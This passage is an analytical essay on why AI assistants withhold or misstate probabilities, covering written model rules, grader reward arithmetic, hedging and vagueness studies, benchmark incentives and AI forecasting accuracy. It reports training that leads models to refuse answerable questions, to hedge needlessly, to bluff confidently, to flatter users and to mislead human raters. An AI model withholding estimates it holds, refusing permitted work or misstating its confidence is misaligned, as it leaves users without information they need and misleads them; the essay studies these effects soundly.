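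The third case is a number that the user may not want. Anthropic's example is someone facing a difficult diagnosis, who may want to talk through their situation without hearing how likely a treatment is to work. Claude should gently find out what the person wants to know. This is a reason not to volunteer the odds, but it no longer applies once the patient asks for them. A vague answer meant to soothe the patient would then be epistemic cowardice.

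That distinction matters for the anxious patients who got fewer numbers in the study by Jackson and colleagues. They had asked what a word such as "rare" meant, so they wanted to understand the risk. Not all of them had asked for a figure, but anxious wording alone is weak evidence that someone would rather not have one. Anthropic's approach would be to find out whether each patient wanted a figure.

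OpenAI deals with unwelcome answers mainly through its rules on honesty. In February 2025, it allowed white lies needed to be a good conversational partner. By April, it had ruled out even white lies told to make someone feel better. Both versions of the rules include an example in which a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she'll ever forgive him. Replying "I'm sure she'll forgive you if you're truly sorry" counts as a violation. The approved reply is sympathetic, says the assistant can't predict her response and offers to discuss how people rebuild trust.

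The approved reply avoids false comfort without answering the question. There are no good base rates for whether this girlfriend will forgive him, and a percentage might well be cruel as well as unreliable, but the assistant could still have told him what tends to make forgiveness more or less likely. A model that generalized too broadly from this example might start telling house sellers that it can't predict how buyers will respond.

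OpenAI's February version also had a rule against lying by omission, which included deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. This rule had more authority than the guideline on uncertainty. An assistant could break it by leaving out the failure rate when a seller plainly believes that an accepted offer is as good as a completed sale. The default against percentages would not justify the omission, since the assistant could say "roughly one in four" instead.

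### Is a conversational default a good idea?

One argument for the default is that a percentage can give false precision by suggesting that somebody has counted something. The National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994), a US report on air pollution, separates uncertainty about a physical quantity, such as the concentration of a pollutant, from uncertainty about which theory or assumptions are correct. Scientists can often quantify the first kind, but the data can't supply a figure for the second. For example, the rate of failed house sales comes from records, but the chance that a proposed reform will halve that rate depends on untested assumptions about how buyers would react. If an assistant put that chance at "35%", a user might take the figure for something firmer than a judgement.

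The other argument is readability, since assistants answer in ordinary prose and a recipe with a probability after every step would be tiresome. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) argue that language models need to signal their confidence because they often state doubtful answers very confidently. They discuss signalling it in words, which can fit into a conversation without interrupting it.

The false-precision argument is weaker than it looks, because rounding works for probabilities as well as for quantities. OpenAI's answer to the megafauna question gave a rounded number, and "about 25%" or "somewhere between 20% and 35%" is no more precise than "100-150 species". An assistant can also explain that its figure is a judgement and name the assumption behind it.

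OpenAI's suggested phrases for expressing uncertainty distinguish having no guess from having an unsure one, but "I think" can introduce a guess that is 55% or 85% likely to be right. Models also use such phrases inconsistently, which makes it even harder for readers to tell how likely a guess is to be right.

Leaving users to ask for numbers also has a drawback, which probably affects those who know least about the subject the most. Someone who knows that house sales have a published failure rate will ask for it, but someone who doesn't may think "it might fall through" is all anyone could tell them.

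The conversational default therefore suits passing claims, where a number would only add clutter, but it makes much less sense when the user asks how likely something is or when the probability would change their decision.

### How much the rules explain

Models do not always follow their developers' written rules. OpenAI acknowledged in October 2025 that its production models did not yet fully reflect its Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured how closely OpenAI's models followed it, using 596 prompts that tested 225 clauses. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a reply counted as compliant if its median score was 6 or 7. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

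Those scores cover the whole document, so they don't show how often models follow the guideline on uncertainty. A score for that guideline alone would be unreliable anyway, because there were fewer than three prompts per clause on average. A high score also wouldn't mean that a model often gave numbers, since a model that never volunteers a percentage is complying with the default.

OpenAI also adjusts its models' hedging directly. According to its release notes, a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing" in response to user feedback. A model's hedging could therefore change even if the guideline did not.

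ChatGPT was refusing to forecast inflation in mid-2023, before OpenAI had published any version of the Model Spec, which is another reason not to attribute all avoidance of numbers to the published rules. An unpublished rule could still have been responsible, because OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) says the first draft reflected documentation that the company already used.

OpenAI's rules also can't explain why other companies' models leave out numbers. In the study by Jackson and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.0 did so about as often as ChatGPT-4o. Google may have had a similar rule, or both companies' training methods may have rewarded the same kind of careful-sounding answer.

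## How training rewards could teach hedging, and what the tests show

If a grader scores hedges higher, on average, than estimates, training can teach an assistant to leave out numbers even when no written rule discourages them. There is now direct evidence that some graders do this, although most of the better-known studies found that training pushed models towards confidence.

### When a hedge earns more than an answer

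Suppose a grader gives *a* points for an answer it judges right, takes away *b* points for one it judges wrong, and gives *h* points for a hedge. If an answer has a probability *p* of being judged right, it earns *pa* − (1 − *p*)*b* on average. Committing to it pays only when

$$pa - (1-p)b > h, \quad \text{which means} \quad p > \frac{b+h}{a+b}$$

With *a* = 1, *b* = 3 and *h* = 0.2, the threshold is 3.2/4, or 80%. This is an asymmetric penalty, because a wrong answer loses more points than a right one gains, while a hedge loses none. If the grader looks only at whether the event happened, a well-founded 70% forecast scores 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 on average, while a hedge scores 0.2.

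Under the same rewards, an assistant would give the seller of the flat an estimate only after much of the risk has passed. When the offer is new, saying "there's a 75% chance that your sale goes through" earns the assistant 0.75 − 0.75 = 0 on average, so it does better by being vague. Four weeks later, the chance has risen to about 84% and giving that number earns 0.36 on average, which is more than it would get for being vague.

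Other rewards give very different thresholds:

| Right answer earns (*a*) | Wrong answer costs (*b*) | Hedge earns (*h*) | Chance of being right above which answering pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0% |

*TIAR* (2026), a paper on training models to abstain, derives the 50% threshold for a reward of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A grader that gives half marks for a hedge and zero for a wrong answer produces the same threshold. If a hedge scores the same as a wrong answer, whether both earn nothing or both are penalised equally, the model should always guess, however poor the guess.

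OpenAI's published ranking of outcomes is compatible with any threshold between 0% and 100%.

If the grader checks only whether a forecast leans toward yes or no, "75%" and "99%" earn the same reward, so a model that has decided to commit gains nothing by stating the probability it believes. The same marking rule can therefore teach a model to hedge when its confidence is below the threshold for committing, and to overstate its confidence once it passes that threshold.

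### Why forecasts are exposed

A rater can't wait to see whether a house sale completes, so the *p* in the formula is the chance that the rater will *judge* the answer right. That chance may have little to do with how good the forecast is.

A number gives the rater something to disagree with. A rater who knows the government's failure rate may mark "about 25%" as too low, and one who knows TwentyCi's may mark "about a third" as too high. Neither can fault "it's possible, but most sales go ahead", which also fits whether the sale completes or collapses.

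A rater who doesn't yet know the outcome can't prove "about 25%" wrong either, so they may reward it for sounding informed, and would perhaps do the same for an invented 12%. Whether raters punish or reward numbers therefore has to be tested.

### A reward model that disliked "I think"

In the best-known test, an openly available reward model scored hedged answers lower than plain ones. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, gave it questions about capital cities, with replies worded in about 30 ways. Plain statements such as "It's Nouakchott" scored 4.03 on average, strengthened ones ("I'm 100% certain") 0.82, and weakened ones ("I'm not sure, maybe") −1.86. A model trained on these scores would learn to drop "I think" whether or not it was sure.

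The human choices used to train the reward model also disfavored hedging, but only slightly. Weakening phrases appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Strengthening phrases were also a little more common in the rejected texts, so raters didn't favor emphatic wording either. The reward model may have turned the raters' mild dislike of hedging into a strong penalty.

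Zhou and colleagues also compared versions of GPT-3 from different stages of training. The base model and the version trained on example responses used more weakening phrases than strengthening ones, and the version with RLHF did the opposite. This is evidence against the idea that preference training causes reluctance, at least for the multiple-choice questions tested and for models now several years old.

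In their experiment, users evidently took a plain statement as a confident one, which is why a missing hedge matters. Participants saw hard questions about capitals and the opening words of a reply from an AI called Marvin, then chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time when the opening expressed confidence, and just as often when it was plain. When the opening expressed doubt, they looked the answer up about 90% of the time.

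In a 50-round scored version of the game, relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up scored zero. For some participants, Marvin was overconfident in five of the first 20 rounds. They made the right choice 76% of the time in the rounds with miscalibrated answers and 86% in the later rounds, when Marvin's wording was accurate again. When Marvin was underconfident instead, the figures were 66% and 98%. Needless hedging did more harm while it lasted, but participants recovered from it almost completely, which they didn't do after overconfidence. Each version had only about 25 participants, so these figures are rough.

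### Why benchmarks reward guessing

Much of the pressure towards confident answers comes from tests with an answer key. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students who guess in a hard exam because a blank earns nothing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, which the same researchers published in *Nature* in 2026, develops the argument.

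Their proof covers any test that gives one point for a right answer and none for anything else. "I don't know" always scores zero, but at least one possible answer has some chance of being right, so giving it scores more than zero on average. Abstaining is therefore never the best strategy, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. This is the case in the table where both *b* and *h* are zero.

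Most of the tests that developers care about work this way. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, only WildBench gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even on WildBench, "I don't know" would probably score 3 or 4 out of 10, while a fair answer that contains false claims would score 5 or 6.

Penalizing wrong answers can change which model ranks higher. On 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while its GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right, 20.8% wrong and gave no answer to the rest. By accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher. If the test added a point for each right answer and subtracted one for each wrong answer, GPT-5-mini would rank higher, scoring −5 per hundred questions to o4-mini's −56.

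GPT-5-mini's abstentions were mostly justified. When the researchers told it that only correct answers would earn credit, it answered nearly every question, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%. It gave about 62 more answers per hundred questions, of which roughly six were right. An auditor who counted only abstentions might have called the model evasive, even though it would have answered most of those questions incorrectly.

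Benchmarks contribute to false answers only indirectly, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plainer account of the same work, acknowledges. Developers use the scores to choose between models, data and training methods. False confidence can also begin before preference training. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in a model's pretraining data appear only once, the pretrained model should be expected to make up at least 20% of birthdays.

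This explains bluffing about facts much better than it explains refusing to estimate, because a model that had learned only from answer keys would give the seller a number every time.

### Training on agreement and on outcomes

Training for approval could also lead to bad estimates by teaching sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, trained the model Qwen3-8B to agree with wrong answers planted in the prompt. Responses scored +1 for agreeing with the planted answer, −1 for contradicting it, and +0.2 for hedging. Confident wording added a bonus of up to 0.5.

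On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy rose only slightly, from 0.097 to 0.103. A difference that small could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.38), so the calibration did not collapse, despite the paper's title.

The experiment also couldn't have taught much hedging. The formula gives a threshold of 60% for these rewards, even without the bonus, but a model that agreed with the planted answer was certain to score +1, more than the 0.2 it would get for hedging. Sahoo also measured confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to options A to D, so a change in wording alone would not have shown up.

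Training on real outcomes can also produce overconfidence. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which its developer had trained to forecast using automatically checked answers. The model was overconfident at all ten settings for how randomly it chose its words. Sarfati and colleagues point out that a reward for correctness alone scores a wrong answer the same whether it was confident or cautious, so accuracy can improve while calibration gets worse.

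They then trained small classifiers to predict from the model's internal activity whether its forecast was right. The classifiers' predictions were much better calibrated than the model's stated confidence. In a test on a larger model from the same family, the answer and its stated confidence were largely fixed before the model began to reason. This makes it more plausible that an assistant has a rough estimate available when it replies vaguely, although a model built for forecasting may differ from a general chatbot.

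These studies mostly show that training rewards push assistants towards confidence. We would need evidence that graders reward vague answers before concluding that preference training makes assistants avoid giving numbers.

### Graders that favour vague answers

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) produced pairs of replies to 100 questions about research on language processing, with one reply in each pair vaguer than the other. People, four reward models and three commercial language models then judged the pairs. The reward models and the language models both chose the vaguer reply more often than people did. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs.

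Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements are harder to falsify and so lose fewer points in the training data. This is almost exactly the proposed mechanism, but they offer it only as a possible explanation and didn't test it. They also don't use "vagueness" to mean leaving out a probability. One of their examples is a reply stating that exercise "supports health" instead of explaining that it reduces visceral fat.

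In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) trace the pressure to hedge from the grader to the trained model. They changed phrases like "there is" to "there appears to be" in 96 replies about images and added openings such as "Based on the visual information in the image", without changing the claims. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 all scored the altered replies higher, by 0.17 to 0.20 points, where the originals averaged between 2.1 and 2.4. The three models also flagged slightly fewer of the altered replies as containing false claims.

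The researchers then looked at a training set in which language models had picked the better of two replies. The chosen replies contained 1.48 times as many hedging phrases as the rejected ones. After preference training on those choices, a small model hedged 2.3 times as often as before and used "seems to be" 4.1 times as often.

So preference training can teach hedging, and using current models as judges can push training in that direction. The test can't separate the effect of "appears to be" from that of the padded openings, because the judges were shown both together. The hedged replies still answered the question, as in "There appears to be a dog." None of the replies in the study withheld the answer, as "it's hard to say" would.

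### How penalties spread from hard questions to easy ones

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing the formula itself in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on factual questions, giving a point for a right answer, a penalty for a wrong one and zero for abstaining. A perfectly rational model would answer whenever its chance of being right exceeded the threshold, but the trained models stopped answering almost entirely.

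The training set mixed questions the model usually got right with others it usually got wrong, in proportions that made answering everything a losing strategy. The researchers tested the smaller model on 500 separate questions that it could answer. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was right 94% to 97% of the time.

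The penalties on hard questions caused this. In a control run, Che and colleagues removed only the rewards and penalties for hard questions, and the model kept answering. Their explanation is that training adjusted a general willingness to answer that affected both easy and hard questions. Once the model rarely answered, it rarely earned the point that would have encouraged it to answer again. Developers normally add a term that discourages a model from drifting too far from its original behaviour, but the effect of that term also weakened. Meanwhile, the average reward rose towards zero, so the training would have looked successful on a chart.

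For forecasts, this could mean that penalising an assistant for bad numbers on unpredictable questions, such as next month's share prices, also stops it from giving the seller a sound failure rate. This is the best available explanation of how a model could leave out numbers it has learned.

These results call for some caution because the researchers built the question mix to meet the conditions for collapse. The model also chose between answering and refusing with its first word, unlike in ordinary evasive prose. In one run, a larger model stopped answering for about 6,000 steps and then recovered. Che and colleagues note that two earlier methods with penalties, one of them *TIAR*, reduced false answers without runaway refusal. Both methods set the penalty equal to the reward, and their training questions may have been easier on average.

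A common training method can also change the penalty without the designer noticing. It samples several replies to each question and rescales their scores according to how much they vary. When the model rarely answers, each set of replies contains at most one answer, and after rescaling it makes no difference whether a mistake loses 1 point or 9. A designer who sets the penalty *b* at 4.5 to get a threshold of 82% then gets a threshold of 50%, and the model learns to answer questions on which it is only 60% sure. A penalty meant to discourage guessing can therefore stop the model from answering at one stage of training and lead it to guess at another.

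### What forecasts themselves show

There is less direct evidence about forecasts. Some researchers clearly expect models to refuse. The prompt in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) requires a probability "UNDER ALL CIRCUMSTANCES" and instructs the model to use the base rate if it can't answer. Prompts like this are sensible for measuring accuracy, but they also hide any tendency the model has to avoid giving a number.

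Models don't consistently lean towards caution when they are made to give numbers. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) examines forecasts of whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed. About 75% of the trials were, and the models' average forecasts ran from 66% to 71%. Hedging towards 50% would produce that gap, but so would pessimism about trials. Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini were more accurate than the base rate, with Brier scores of 0.101 to 0.130 against 0.193, though some of that accuracy may come from remembering outcomes. DeepSeek was overconfident, answering exactly 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials, and scored worse than the base rate.

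The many forecasts near 50% that Schoenegger and colleagues collected are not good evidence of trained caution either. They were more common on questions from financial and economic data services than on questions from Wikipedia or the forecasting sites Metaculus and Polymarket. If the models had simply learned to avoid committing, the source of the question would probably matter less.

A subtler form of avoidance could come from training on outcomes. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026), a review of forecasting systems, warns that rewards based only on outcomes are noisy and may, in some set-ups, encourage a model to repeat the base rate. The model would then always give the seller a number but ignore the survey's findings.

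Comparing a base model with its tuned version should show what the later training changed. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the two versions of Llama 2 and found that the base model was well calibrated, while the chat version's answers depended more on how the question was worded. But a model can be poorly calibrated in this way without being reluctant to give numbers. A base model that gives a sale a 75% chance of completing may write "it will complete" in about 75% of its continuations. A model with the same estimate that is rewarded for being right should write it every time, because that is the more likely answer. How often the tuned model writes this therefore no longer reveals its estimate, though it might still give a good one if asked. A test of reluctance would compare how often each version volunteers a probability and how accurate those probabilities are.

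None of these studies examined the instructions given to raters or the safety data that developers use for medical, legal and financial topics. If developers deliberately teach caution about numbers, the evidence would most likely be there.

### A hypothesis that fits most of the evidence

Much of this can be reconciled if training rewards guessing on some questions and vagueness on others. A hedge earns nothing when the grader has an answer key, so training rewards guessing. But if the outcome is unknown or the subject is sensitive, the grader can't reward a number for being right and can still object to it, so training rewards vagueness. The same assistant could then confidently guess a person's birthday but avoid estimating a medical risk.

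This would explain the unhedged wrong answers that Sadi and colleagues found on factual questions, and the missing numbers that Jackson and colleagues found when patients were anxious or the condition was severe. The overconfidence of Eternis-Forecaster also fits, because its developer trained it with checked answers, which treats a forecast like a question with a known answer.

It remains a hypothesis, and some of the evidence doesn't fit it well. The judges in the image study could check the claims against the picture, yet they still rated hedged wording higher. Perhaps graders who have been told to look for false claims penalize "appears to be" less, whatever the subject. If so, the grader's instructions matter more than whether the answer is known. On medical topics, written rules could also produce the whole pattern without any preference for hedging among raters.

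### An experiment to settle it

The first stage would be cheap and need no training. Researchers would take several hundred forecasting questions that have since resolved and write four replies to each, giving a well-founded probability, an overconfident one, a vague phrase and a disclaimer. Human raters, reward models and language-model judges would all score the same replies to the same questions, but only half the graders would see the outcomes.

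The questions should come in pairs with similar base rates, one sensitive and one not. For example, the chance that an operation causes a complication could be paired with the chance that a house sale falls through. Some graders should also receive a rule against volunteering percentages, to measure how much of the effect comes from instructions. The scores would give direct estimates of *a*, *b* and *h* for each condition, and the formula would convert them into thresholds. If graders who don't know the outcome still score a good probability above a vague phrase on both kinds of question, that would count against the hypothesis even before anyone trains a model.

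The second stage would train copies of one base model, each with a different group of graders. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) provides a precedent, comparing training on an imperfect reward with training on whether the answers were correct. When the reward was based on the true answers, human approval of the model's output and the rate at which people accepted wrong answers both rose much less.

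After training, researchers would ask every copy new questions in the audit's three forms. If the hypothesis is right, the copy whose graders didn't know the outcomes should give fewer numbers when asked openly, especially on sensitive topics, while its Brier score under the required format stays about the same. The copy whose graders saw the outcomes should give more numbers, and more of them near 0% or 100%. If a copy becomes less willing to answer and its Brier score also gets worse, training has damaged its forecasting as well as its candour. If both copies become equally vague, the graders' knowledge of the outcomes isn't the cause, and their instructions become the most likely explanation.

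One more copy of the model would test for spillover. As in the control from the study by Che and colleagues, graders would score only its answers to questions that aren't sensitive. If that copy gives house sellers numbers and the fully trained copy doesn't, caution learned on medical questions has spread to house sales.

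## When to give a single number

Training an assistant to volunteer numbers is worthwhile only if the numbers help people. They help most when someone has to choose between options, because the same vague word can describe probabilities that call for opposite choices. To be useful, the number also has to be reasonably accurate. As of late 2026, AI forecasts are accurate enough to use on many questions, although ordinary chatbots still seem to be less accurate than systems built for forecasting.

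### Booking the van

Suppose the seller of the flat can save £200 by booking a removal van today rather than nearer the date, but will lose a £600 deposit if the sale falls through. If the chance of the sale falling through is *p*, booking now gains (1 − *p*) × £200 and loses *p* × £600 on average, so it is worthwhile only when *p* is below 25%.

On average, booking early gains the seller £120 if the sale has a 10% chance of falling through, but loses £120 if the chance is 40%. "There's a real possibility that it falls through" fairly describes both, so a seller who hears only that can't tell whether to book early.

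The two published failure rates fall on either side of the threshold. Booking gains £8 on average if 24% of sales fail and loses £67 if one in three do. The seller would see that the decision is close and could settle it on other grounds, such as how much they would hate looking for a van at the last minute. After four weeks, the updated estimates are 16% and 24%, and booking is better at both, though only just at 24%.

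A seller can also use numerical estimates to compare offers. If a cash buyer's offer has a 10% chance of collapsing and a higher offer has a 30% chance, the seller can decide whether the extra money is worth the additional 20 percentage points of risk. Anyone who keeps the assistant's estimates can later check whether they were calibrated, which would be impossible if the assistant had told every seller that collapse was "possible".

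### How differently people read the same words

Mauboussin and Mauboussin (2018) surveyed 1,700 people about 23 such words and phrases in *If You Say Something Is "Likely," How Likely Do People Think It Is?* Most readings of "real possibility" fell between about 20% and 80%. A seller would book the van if they took the phrase to mean 20%, but not if they took it to mean 80%.

Even experienced readers seem to interpret probability words differently. The same article describes an earlier exercise in which about two dozen NATO officers, who were used to reading intelligence reports, assigned numbers to probability words. They agreed on some words and differed widely on others.

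A larger, more recent survey had a similar result. More than 5,000 people took the online quiz that Kucharski describes in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*. "Realistic possibility" had the widest spread of answers of any phrase in the quiz, although the UK officially defines it as 40% to 50%. When people had to say whether "could happen" or "might happen" was more likely, they split almost evenly. They had volunteered for a quiz about probability, so they may not be typical readers.

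Such a misunderstanding may have contributed to the failure of the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion. As Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) recount in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were good. The general who wrote the report said they had expected people to read the phrase as "not too good".

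An AI assistant may also attach a different number to a word than the reader does. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* asked 19 models to put numbers on 11 expressions of probability and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people, and agreed with them closely on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They tended to give the other expressions higher numbers than people did. The biggest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among models and 37% among people.

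A patient who reads that side effects are "unlikely" may therefore imagine a smaller risk than the model estimated. The size of the gap is uncertain, because the human figures are decades old and the researchers tried only one wording of each instruction.

The strongest models are fairly consistent with themselves. When models turned a number into a word and then back into a number, GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5 points on average and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6. Among smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5 was off by 15 points and Llama 3 8B by 27.7, which is worse than the 25 points expected from answering "50" every time. So for the best models, most of the confusion comes from differences between readers, which further training of the model wouldn't remove.

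### What rounding costs a forecaster

Words for probability would be less precise than numbers even if every reader understood them perfectly. Friedman and colleagues measured how much this matters, using 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 in tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The volunteers answered 380 questions about events such as elections and nuclear tests, giving their answers as percentages.

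The researchers replaced each percentage with the midpoint of a broader category and recalculated the Brier scores. With three categories, for example, every forecast from 67% to 100% became 83.3%. Two categories correspond to phrases like "we believe", three to low, medium and high confidence, and seven to a scale of terms such as "unlikely" and "very likely". The table shows how much worse the Brier scores became on average.

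| Forecasters | Two categories | Three categories | Seven equal categories | Seven official US intelligence categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| All forecasters | 31.4% | 11.8% | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| Superforecasters | 562.0% | 236.1% | 40.4% | 6.1% |

Superforecasters were the top 2% of performers each year. Their losses from rounding look enormous partly because their original scores were so good. A forecast of 2% for something that doesn't happen scores 0.0004, and rounding it to 25% multiplies that score more than 150 times, to 0.0625. Even on the median question, rounding to two categories made their scores 142% worse.

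In the last column, using seven carefully defined terms reduced the whole group's accuracy by less than 1%, so a forecaster and a reader who shared the same definitions could do nearly as well with words as with numbers. But the calculation assumes that the reader translates every term into exactly the right midpoint, and the surveys show that readers don't. The real losses are therefore probably larger than those in the table.

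When Friedman and colleagues rounded the most extreme forecasts, those below about 14% or above about 86%, the group's median score improved slightly. Many people who said 3% would have done as well to say 7%. But superforecasters' extreme forecasts became much less accurate when rounded. An assistant should therefore have a good forecasting record before it gives figures like 2% or 98%.

Officials often avoid numbers because they fear that numbers will sound too authoritative and encourage rash decisions. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2015) tested this in survey experiments with national security professionals. Participants who received numbers instead of words were less likely to support risky actions and more willing to gather further information.

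### How accurate AI forecasts are

In 2023 there was little reason to use a chatbot's forecasts. That year, researchers entered GPT-4 in a three-month tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. According to their paper, which a commenter quotes under dynomight's *Are language models good at making predictions?* (2023), GPT-4 had an average Brier score of 0.20, against 0.07 for the human forecasters (lower is better). It did not do significantly better than answering 50% every time. In dynomight's own test on 5,000 questions from the prediction market Manifold, GPT-4 was overconfident. Events it gave a 20% chance happened 35% to 40% of the time.

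The best AI systems are now about level with the best human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a Metaculus contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, far too little to show that they were better (*p* = 0.935). A year earlier, they had won by 20 points. However, four of the professionals beat every bot, and a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points. A user with a typical bot would have had noticeably worse forecasts than the top bot team's result suggests.

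Results are similar on ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters what it finds. Several models then make forecasts, and another model evaluates their reasoning and produces a final number.

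Models with no special tuning forecast less accurately than the best specialised system. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) gives ForecastBench scores on a scale where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50. Superforecasters scored 68.9, the best specialised system 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and untuned models just over 61. Harford's description implies Brier scores of about 0.10 for the first two, 0.14 for ordinary people and 0.15 for the untuned models.

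An assistant with web search probably forecasts somewhat better than an untuned model without it. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot combining Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a news search came 33rd against 1,130 people in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup. But it also came 33rd against the 54 people who answered the most questions, which put it in the lower half of that group. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialised ones, and expects them to match top humans by the end of the year.

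There are reasons to discount the ForecastBench results a little. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Some questions also come from prediction markets, and the systems can see the market price. *The copier line* (2026) calculates that 442 of 527 entrants did worse than that price and that none demonstrably beat it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the argument, but the figure comes from the institute that runs ForecastBench.

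Copying a market price gives a good answer to a question about the next interest rate decision, but there is no market on whether the seller's flat will sell. ForecastBench's other questions are more relevant to the seller. It generates them from published statistics, and they have no market price. AI systems matched superforecasters on those questions in May 2026. The seller's question is much like them, because a good answer starts from a published rate and adjusts it for a few details.

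Assistants deserve less trust on "what if" questions, such as whether dropping the price by £5,000 would make the sale safer. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts about a year ago, and that the experts he spoke to think AI still trails superforecasters. Forecasts about AI have also been poor. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, during the year, but it solved one within months.

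### Survival estimates for people with cancer

"How long do I have?" is one of the hardest questions an assistant gets, and the assistant may say nothing useful in reply. Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*, tested how good the answers would be. They turned cancer patients' records into short written descriptions and asked GPT-5.6 Sol for the probability that each patient would still be alive at six-month intervals up to ten years. They then calculated an expected survival time from those probabilities.

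They compared the results with those of random survival forests, a statistical method. They trained a separate forest on thousands of patients for each combination of cancer and dataset, while GPT-5.6 Sol received no examples. The patients had lung, breast, colorectal, pancreatic or prostate cancer and came from two US datasets, the public MSK-CHORD and one belonging to the Providence health network. The Providence dataset is private, so GPT-5.6 Sol can't have memorised it. The table gives average errors in years for four of the ten comparisons.

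| Cancer and dataset | GPT-5.6 Sol | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Lung, MSK-CHORD | 2.35 | 2.16 |
| Pancreatic, Providence | 2.93 | 2.77 |
| Prostate, MSK-CHORD | 5.52 | 6.58 |
| Colorectal, Providence | 7.71 | 6.54 |

GPT-5.6 Sol came close to the trained models for several cancers and had a smaller error than they did for prostate cancer in MSK-CHORD. When the researchers repeated the questions, a patient's expected survival typically varied by only about three months. But an error of five or seven years is large for anyone trying to plan. The errors are also partly estimates, because many patients were still alive when the records ended and the researchers had to project when they would die. In the Providence breast cancer group, more than half the patients were alive after 20 years, and the researchers advise caution about GPT-5.6 Sol's smaller error there.

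The study has no simple base rate for comparison, but one of its side experiments provides a rough substitute. Given only basic facts such as age and sex, the trained model for lung cancer in MSK-CHORD barely distinguished higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones, and its average error was 3.34 years. Given all the information, its error fell to 2.17 years. GPT-5.6 Sol's error was 2.35 years, which is about 85% of that improvement, without any training on the dataset. It was therefore using the details of each case, mainly the stage of the disease and whether it had progressed.

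GPT-5.6 Sol was worse than the trained model at ranking patients for every cancer in both datasets. The study's measure of ranking is roughly how often a model correctly picks which of two patients will die sooner, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For prostate cancer in MSK-CHORD, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.75 and the trained model scored 0.82, even though GPT-5.6 Sol's average error was smaller. The reason may be a milder version of Ann's problem in the house-sale table, because estimates that are about right on average can still miss many of the differences between people.

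GPT-5.6 Sol's probabilities were poorly calibrated, failing a statistical test of calibration for all ten combinations of cancer and dataset. (The paper's discussion mentions two passes, but its results table shows none.) The trained models passed for all five cancers in MSK-CHORD but for only one at Providence, so poor calibration wasn't unique to the language model. On average, GPT-5.6 Sol's survival curves were closest to actual survival for the first three years in MSK-CHORD and the first five at Providence. After that, they were usually too pessimistic.

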